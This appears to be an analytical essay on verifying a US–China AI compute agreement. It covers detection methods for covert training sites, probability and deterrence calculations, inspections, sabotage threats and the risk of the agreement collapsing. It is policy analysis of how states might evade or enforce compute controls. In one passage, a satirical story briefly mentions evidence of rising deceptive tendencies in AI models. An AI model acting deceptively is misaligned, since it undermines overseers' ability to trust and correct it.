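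Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and argue that each, if fully developed, could check compliance by itself:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure power use, heat and similar signals
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Several of these layers help less with hidden sites than with declared ones. Verifiers can't install taps or sensors in a building they don't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore combine those two layers with records that follow every chip from the factory to its destruction, or with servers that stop working if their owner breaks the rules. Neither method can start on chips made before the agreement until somebody finds them. Of the six layers, only chip records and the three that depend largely on people help against a hidden stock of older chips.

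Harack and colleagues divide the methods into four kinds: outside observation, including satellites and espionage; mechanisms on the chips; mechanisms elsewhere in the data centre; and evidence from personnel. Their report shares an author, Miles Brundage, with the report by Baker and colleagues, but the two differ on how to find hidden sites. Harack and colleagues say outside observation plays a crucial role in stopping states from leaving sites undeclared. Baker and colleagues count intelligence as a full layer but treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a state could evade them by hiding or scattering its chips.

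Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers or interviews could form a complete layer of verification, although they call the effectiveness of both unclear. By contrast, Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, but useful because governments could quickly set up ways to collect it.

Some of this disagreement comes from scale. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips, together or scattered, working for months, which usually involves many people. Harack and colleagues also want checks on small data centres. For a project on Plan A's scale, satellite surveillance should get more weight than Baker and colleagues give it, because scattering the chips to avoid detection wastes so much training power. Under an agreement like MIRI's, where 32 chips are enough for a serious breach, neither scheme could reliably find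 a violator.

### What honest states would have to reveal

States that comply would have to tell a rival where their AI chips are and who owns them. They would also have to provide sales and disposal records, let verifiers speak to staff, and sometimes open buildings that turn out to have nothing to do with AI.

Baker and colleagues consider lists of chips much less sensitive than models or training data. A rival could use such a list to choose targets in a war, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellites would probably reveal most large data centres anyway.

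Military computing is a harder case. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which verifiers could monitor even after the owner moved them to a secret location. The secrecy would protect the data centres from attack, but a state caught with an undeclared site could claim it was one of the permitted secret ones, unless verifiers could identify each container. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of that equipment.

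False alarms would add to the burden of inspections. If only one in 20 suspected sites were doing covert training, inspectors would search 19 innocent sites for each one they found, and some of the 19 might be military bases. The two states could limit the intrusion by agreeing beforehand on what inspectors may look at and what they may ask staff.

### Methods against layouts

The ratings below are rough judgements for a state-run project with about 1.5 million H100e.

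| Method | Access needed from the suspected state | One large site | Medium sites | Small nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | none | good | fair | none |
| Power records | grid data or meters, unless spies obtain the data | good | fair | none |
| Chip registry | declarations, sales records and sample inspections | fair | fair | fair |
| Location checks | suitable chips and nearby servers | poor for old chips, fair for new ones | poor for old chips, fair for new ones | poor for old chips, fair for new ones |
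| Financial tracing | little for foreign purchases, a lot for domestic ones | fair | fair | fair |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | none for whistleblowers, private meetings with staff for interviews | poor | poor to fair | fair |
| Human and signals intelligence | none | good | good | fair |
| Challenge inspections | entry at short notice | good with a lead | good with a lead | poor |

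## From suspicion to discovery, and what a rival state does next

A warm building on a thermal image is weak evidence of a covert project. So is a batch of chips missing from a registry, or a researcher who left a declared company without telling colleagues where they were going. The rival government has to combine such signals, judge whether together they are strong enough to act on, and choose a response that leaves it better off than doing nothing.

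### How the risk of exposure adds up

Suppose a project has N sites, and each site has a chance p per year of giving itself away, independently of the others. Over T years, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

The table uses an illustrative p of 0.1%. Nobody has measured the real figure.

| Sites | Exposed within one year | Exposed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
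| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 99% | almost certain |

Real sites are not independent, because the same people plan them, the same suppliers equip them, and the same security service guards them. They tend to be all well hidden or all badly hidden. Suppose the rival can't tell whether the cheating state is careful, with a 0.01% yearly chance of exposure at each site, or careless, with a 0.19% chance, and considers both equally likely. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of exposing a 5,000-site project within a year falls from 99% to about 70%. A careful state would escape notice that year about three times in five. Verifiers who rely on the simple formula, which assumes independence, will be overconfident, especially about large networks run by disciplined governments.

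A rival could also expose a site without exposing the project. If each of 5,000 nodes had a 0.1% chance of being discovered each year, the rival would stumble on about five a year. Losing five would hardly slow the training, and each might look like a small business that had failed to register its servers. A discovery matters much more if investigators can trace the other nodes from it, for instance through a shared supplier. In that case, the common planning that helped to hide the sites makes them easier to find.

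### Fewer chips for longer, or more chips for less time

A cheating state can do the same amount of training with many chips in a short time or with few chips over a long time. If operating the sites were the only thing that could expose them, the risk would be the same either way, because the formula depends only on N × T. A thousand sites running for one year would be as exposed as a hundred running for ten.

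Other risks do depend on the choice. Equipping a site creates a one-off risk, however long the site then runs, which favours a project with few sites. Senior officials and planners could defect or talk in any year, so the risk from them grows with the project's length but not with the number of sites. That favours a short project. The next table assumes, for illustration, a 0.1% yearly risk from running each site, a one-off 0.1% risk from equipping it, and a 5% yearly risk from senior officials and planners.

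| Length of project | Sites needed | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 | 87% |
| 2 years | 500 | 80% |
| 5 years | 200 | 77% |
| 10 years | 100 | 80% |

With these numbers, the project is safest if it lasts four to five years. If better sales records doubled the risk of equipping a site, the safest length would rise to a little over six years. Auditing chip sales is therefore useful even when it catches nobody, because it pushes a cheat towards a smaller, slower project. Under Plan A, the delay gives legal developers more time to finish their work, and more of the hidden chips fail before the project ends.

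The same arithmetic is discouraging for a strict agreement like MIRI's. Two nodes running for two years would have about a 10% chance of exposure. Nearly all of that risk would come from the people at the top, whom a project that small might not need.

### Detection over the life of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's estimates, described earlier, include a roughly 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. If that figure applies to a project certain to get there in ten years unless discovered, the implied chance of discovery is about 21% a year (0.79^10 ≈ 0.1). If only half of such projects would be fast enough, the implied rate is about 15% a year (0.85^10 ≈ 0.2). The rate is lower still if the 10% also allows for the possibility that nobody tries.

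A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project, assuming governments had dismantled the chip industry. Spread over ten years, 70% is about 11% a year. Neither figure comes from a record of past cases, so both are best read as informed guesses that happen to be within a factor of two of each other.

A constant yearly rate is unrealistic. In the scenario, detection improves greatly by 2040 through technology such as reliable lie detectors and ways to check AI workloads without exposing private data. But concealment may improve too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* simulates a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help others notice. AI speeds up the first kind, while the second improves in occasional steps. The paper concludes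 that detection may eventually not be enough unless governments also control the enabling technologies. For AI, the closest equivalent is controlling chips, which Plan A already includes.

If lie detectors arrive in the late 2030s, they will be too late to catch a project that finishes in 2036. The early 2030s matter most because the monitoring equipment will be new, the inventory of chips will still have gaps, and smuggled and diverted chips will still work.

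### Turning evidence into a probability

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on an existing suspicion. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the state is cheating ÷ how likely it is if the state is honest)

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that China has a covert project, or odds of 1 to 9. They then find a pattern of chip purchases that is five times as likely if China is cheating as if it is honest. This raises the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36%. The evidence is fairly strong, but China is still more likely to be honest than not.

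More evidence helps if it is independent. The table shows how suspicion grows with each further piece of evidence of the same strength.

| Initial suspicion | After one piece | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 36% | 74% | 93% |
| 30% | 68% | 91% | 98% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability, which is partly a political judgement. Two analysts who agree on every fact could start from different probabilities and, after seeing the same two pieces of evidence, reach estimates of 20% and 91%.

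Analysts can also count the same fact twice. A bitcoin mine would show up as a hot building in a thermal image and as a heavy load in a power record, so once analysts have the image, the power record should hardly change their minds.

Each year without a discovery is evidence that a state is complying. If a covert project would have a 20% chance of discovery each year, ten years without a discovery should lower a rival's estimate of the probability that one exists from 10% to about 1%. The same reasoning benefits a state that hides its project well, because its rival also becomes less suspicious over time.

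Evidence that is five times as likely when a state is cheating can still come from honest states fairly often. Suppose a pattern of purchases appears in half of the years when a state is cheating and in a tenth of the years when it is honest. A verifier who watches ten such patterns should expect about one false alarm a year from each honest state, and will need a way to handle these alarms without starting a crisis.

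### How sure a government has to be

Whether 36% is enough depends on what the government plans to do. Let F be the harm done by acting against an innocent state and M the harm done by ignoring a real project. If acting would stop a real project, it is worthwhile once the probability of cheating is above F / (F + M). With illustrative values for the harm, the thresholds are:

| Response | Harm if the state is innocent, relative to ignoring a real project | Suspicion needed |
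|---|---|---|
| Ask to inspect a site | one twentieth | 5% |
| Accuse the state publicly and penalise it | equal | 50% |
| Leave the agreement | double | 67% |
| Attack the site | ten times | 91% |

At 36% suspicion, an American president should probably ask for an inspection but not accuse a nuclear power of breaking a treaty. The thresholds for acting rise if the response might not work. An attack with only an even chance of stopping the project would require about 95% suspicion.

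These thresholds are a reason to have responses available that are milder than an attack. A government that can only do nothing or attack will usually do nothing, and the cheating state can predict that.

### Suspicion, evidence and proof

Intelligence agencies often know more than their governments can make public. A government can act privately on an intercepted phone call, but if it published the call, the other side would learn that the line was tapped and stop using it. Allies, courts and the public need evidence they can examine themselves, and so do the smaller countries whose cooperation would make sanctions work.

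Chip smuggling gives some idea of the gap between suspicion and discovery. Prosecutors and reporters have pursued it for years, but the diverted chips that Epoch AI found in indictments and press investigations come to less than half of its median estimate of the total number smuggled.

On Plan A's central estimate, a cheating state could keep its 1.5 million H100e while the United States was, for example, 80% sure of the violation but unable to prove it. The hidden stock is effectively safe if the United States can act only on proof, but this is less of a problem if the agreement gives it a right to inspect on suspicion.

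Scattered projects are also hard to prove, because the owner of an unregistered node could admit to keeping 32 chips without a licence, pay a fine, and deny any link to a larger training run.

Seized machines may provide proof that two sites were training a model together. In DiLoCo-type training, every replica starts each round from the same shared parameters, so two nodes seized at the same time should hold nearly identical copies of a model. If nobody has published that model, the match is hard to explain innocently. Records showing that encrypted traffic rose and fell at the same times at both sites would be weaker evidence of joint training. To compare the copies, inspectors would need to reach at least two nodes before the staff could wipe them, which is another reason to coordinate raids.

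Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's "trustless" verification still needs a lot of trust. The two states would have to trust each other's initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to spy. This is somewhat unfair to the hardware, since the designs described earlier let each state rely on its own electronics. It is a good objection to the rest, because no device can decide for the states whether a missing batch of chips is a clerical error.

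### When cheating pays

A state is deterred if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Let d be the chance that the rival discovers the project and stops it in time, C the cost of being caught, and V the value of succeeding. The state has no reason to cheat if

d × C > (1 − d) × V

The left side is the expected cost and the right side the expected gain. The chance of being stopped therefore has to be greater than V / (V + C):

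| Value of success compared with the cost of being caught | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|
| one tenth | 9% |
| equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |

Ordinary penalties deter cheating when the expected gain is modest. A company that hopes for slightly better products than its competitors, for example, will be put off by a heavy fine and a moderate chance of paying it. But a state that expects superintelligence to give it permanent military dominance is in the bottom rows of the table. No plausible sanction would outweigh that gain, so verifiers would have to rely almost entirely on stopping the project.

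This makes the rival's willingness to act as important as its ability to detect the project. If the rival has a 90% chance of discovering the project in time but only a 50% chance of responding effectively, d is 45%, and the state will be tempted to cheat unless the harm from being caught is more than 1.2 times the value of success.

The commenter who guessed 70% for espionage added that a state caught cheating in a world that had destroyed its own chip-making machines would very likely be bombed, and concluded that neither the United States nor China would try. By the formula, that conclusion holds if a government values success at less than about 2.3 times the harm of being bombed. Most governments probably would, but a leader who believed that the winner would control the future might value success more highly.

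A government that thinks superintelligence would escape its control has little to gain from building it in secret, so V is small or even negative. But a government that suspects its rival of cheating also has to count what it would lose by staying honest, which makes cheating more attractive. Unresolved suspicion is therefore dangerous even when it is mistaken. If two honest states each think there is a 36% chance that the other is cheating, both may start preparing to cheat.

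### Demanding an inspection

An inspection is the natural first response because it requires little and improves the evidence. Suppose inspectors would have a 70% chance of finding a hidden site if one existed where they searched. A search that finds nothing would then lower a suspicion of 36% to about 14%.

A refusal is also evidence of cheating, but weaker evidence than it seems. If a cheating state would refuse 80% of the time, and an honest one with military secrets 40% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 36% to only about 53%. The agreement can make refusals stronger evidence by giving honest states less reason to refuse, for example by letting them cover sensitive equipment.

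States sometimes end inspections. According to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors to visit its facilities. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia suspended it after invading Ukraine, and inspectors could not have learned much from that decision about whether Russia was complying. A state that intended to start cheating could find a similar political excuse for ending inspections.

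### Penalties and withdrawal

A government can increase sanctions gradually and lift them if it turns out to be wrong. But sanctions are slow, and they can get in the way of restoring the checks. In January 2026, Tufts Now (2026) reported that the United States would engage on arms control only if verification resumed, which Russia rejected while sanctions remained in place.

Withdrawing from the agreement is the response with the clearest precedent. The INF treaty banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Washington worried for years that Russia was violating it, and the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew, according to PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia*. Russia has since dropped its self-imposed limits on deploying the missiles. Withdrawal freed the United States to build them again,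 but it also let Russia build them openly.

Leaving an AI agreement could be worse. If China had hidden 1.5 million H100e and declared 16.5 million, an American withdrawal would free China to train AI on the declared chips too. The United States would also be free to race, and it might well win because it has more chips. But both countries would then be racing openly, and faster than the hidden project could have gone. Under Plan A, the legal stock of chips would also be far larger by then. Withdrawal makes sense mainly if the hidden project is already close to finishing.

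### Starting a covert project in return

A government that couldn't prove its suspicion might quietly copy what it thought its rival was doing. This would avoid a public crisis, keep the legal developers on both sides under control, and help protect it from being left behind.

The drawback is that no outsider would supervise either hidden project, and both states would have strong reasons to hurry. The second state would also find it much harder to complain, since any inspectors it called for would probably ask to visit its own sites too. An agreement could survive this way for years, with both governments praising it in public while it slowed only the companies.

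This response is especially hard to prevent because a government can make it without evidence. The best protection is probably to settle suspicions before the government has had time to build anything.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists would stop dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival heading for a destabilising lead in AI would disable the rival's project, using anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. Proponents think sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another. They combine the threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to make their own country more competitive.

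MAIM needs no treaty, which is a large advantage when political relations are bad. Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, described earlier, uses the same idea but creates the vulnerability deliberately, by placing each country's declared data centres within the other's reach.

Sabotage is much less promising against a covert project, because the attacker must first find the hardware, which is the hardest part of the problem. An attacker could disable one large site by cutting its power, but a network of thousands of nodes has no such single target, and methods like Decoupled DiLoCo let the remaining sites keep training when some fail. A cyberattack on the software that merges the updates might disable the whole network, but only if the attacker could get into that software.

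A state could still punish a hidden project by destroying the cheater's declared data centres, whose locations are known. That increases the penalty for being caught but leaves the hidden chips intact. Most of the cheating state's remaining computing power would then be where its rival couldn't reach it.

### No equivalent of a missile launch

For a threat of sabotage to work, both sides must also know when it applies. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan compares this with nuclear deterrence. American radar stations in Greenland and Canada would detect a Russian missile launch, Russia knows this, and the United States knows that Russia knows. For AI, the critic argues, the equivalent of the radar would be a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing and who might report only that missiles may have been launched.

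A rival can measure a state's chips and power consumption, but these show how much the state could do rather than how far it has got. The same building and power supply might be used to serve customers, train a mediocre model or start an intelligence explosion. A better algorithm might be the most important step, and it leaves no trace outside. A rival that relied on visible signs could attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one had finished.

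The critic thinks this makes states less likely to use mutually assured compute destruction against a runaway AI project and more likely to use it for some other reason. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from a round of mutual destruction. Beijing might worry about an unstable American president. Either government could foresee these risks and refuse to sign.

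Friedman also argues that nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate, while data centres in Mongolia and Canada would be exposed and valuable. During a false alarm, each side would therefore be under pressure to strike or seize them before the other did. This objection is strongest if a state can protect itself by moving first. In Plan A it mostly can't, since attacking the rival's data centres doesn't save its own. But a state would gain a great deal by stopping the rival from carrying out its threat, for example by seizing the site.

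### Steps between a complaint and an attack

The critic also complains more broadly that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators consider the research acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The president telephones Xi Jinping, and after they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

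The critic argues that proper agreements narrow what the parties have to fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. But a procedure acceptable to one side may be unacceptable to the other. With only two parties, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The co-author thought that research transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would be a large improvement on today's situation, even with little structure.

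The two states would do better to agree in advance on a procedure for suspected cheating than to improvise one, and such a procedure seems easier to agree on than one for deciding which research is too dangerous. They could agree that a certain number of missing chips, or a certain unexplained load on the grid, entitles the other state to an inspection within days, and that if the inspection is refused, that state may suspend specified parts of the deal. This wouldn't require a judge to rule on guilt. Friedman recommends similar features for a more modest agreement, including concessions that a state can reverse, outside help in settling disputes, and notice periods before withdrawal.

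### Whether better detection creates political will

Friedman's main criticism is that Plan A treats a political problem as a technical one. Verification can help show whether a state has broken its obligations, but it gives neither state a reason to keep accepting them as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably reject those concessions. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

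Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its part. He thinks Plan A assumes each country has the strengths of both. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but much less suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions, but private companies own its data centres, Congress controls government spending, and treaties need the Senate's consent.

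Other readers question whether China would want the deal. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, is unsure whether it will grow, and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. A confident China might see no need for such an intrusive agreement. One of the plan's authors conceded that this would weaken the case for Chinese participation, but said it would also give the United States more reason to want a deal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor, when a deal that enriched its citizens might reduce the power of the leaders who had to sign it. Another commenter replied that losing the race to the United States would be worse for those leaders.

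These objections concern whether the agreement would ever begin. Friedman reports that the authors individually give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

Political will matters just as much after a discovery. In the commenter's story about an overworked American regulator, described earlier, it takes months for the regulator to ask the president to act. The evidence is that a score for deceptive tendencies in AI models seems to be rising. The president must then persuade other leaders that he would go to war over it if necessary, while also dealing with an actual war and a conference about fish. The story is satire about legal research, but a suspected covert project would compete for attention in the same way, and the evidence for it might be no clearer.

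Better detection helps with this, except when a government has decided it would rather not know about a violation. A photograph of an undeclared data centre is easier to act on than a disputed estimate of missing chips, and a government that expects its rival to have such photographs is less likely to build an undeclared site.

### The chance that the agreement collapses

Friedman reports that the authors themselves estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This is consistent with the figure of about 50% by 2040 mentioned earlier. If the risk is the same each year, it is about 6% a year.

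There is no precise historical rate to compare with the 48% figure. Astral Codex Ten cites START and New START, which together lasted for decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Mikhail Troitskiy told Tufts Now that arms control depends on the broader political relationship and that treaties rarely survive its collapse. On that view, a war over Taiwan would endanger an AI agreement more than a hidden data centre would, and 48% looks reasonable or even a little optimistic for two rivals in the middle of a technological revolution.

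A cheating state would consider the same odds. If the yearly chance of discovery were 20%, the agreement would collapse before the covert project was discovered only about 23% of the time. If the yearly chance were 5%, the agreement would collapse first about 56% of the time. After a collapse, the project would no longer need to be secret, and the cheating state would begin the new race with years of research that its rival had not done.

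So a government might start a covert project only as insurance against the agreement's failure, with no plan to win while the agreement lasted. Threats of punishment do little to remove this motive, because the government doesn't expect the agreement to last long enough to be enforced. Plan A partly addresses the motive by letting each country openly store some chips beyond the other's reach. A government with a legal reserve has less need for a secret one, although the reserve would give it only chips to restart with, not the research that a running project would have produced.
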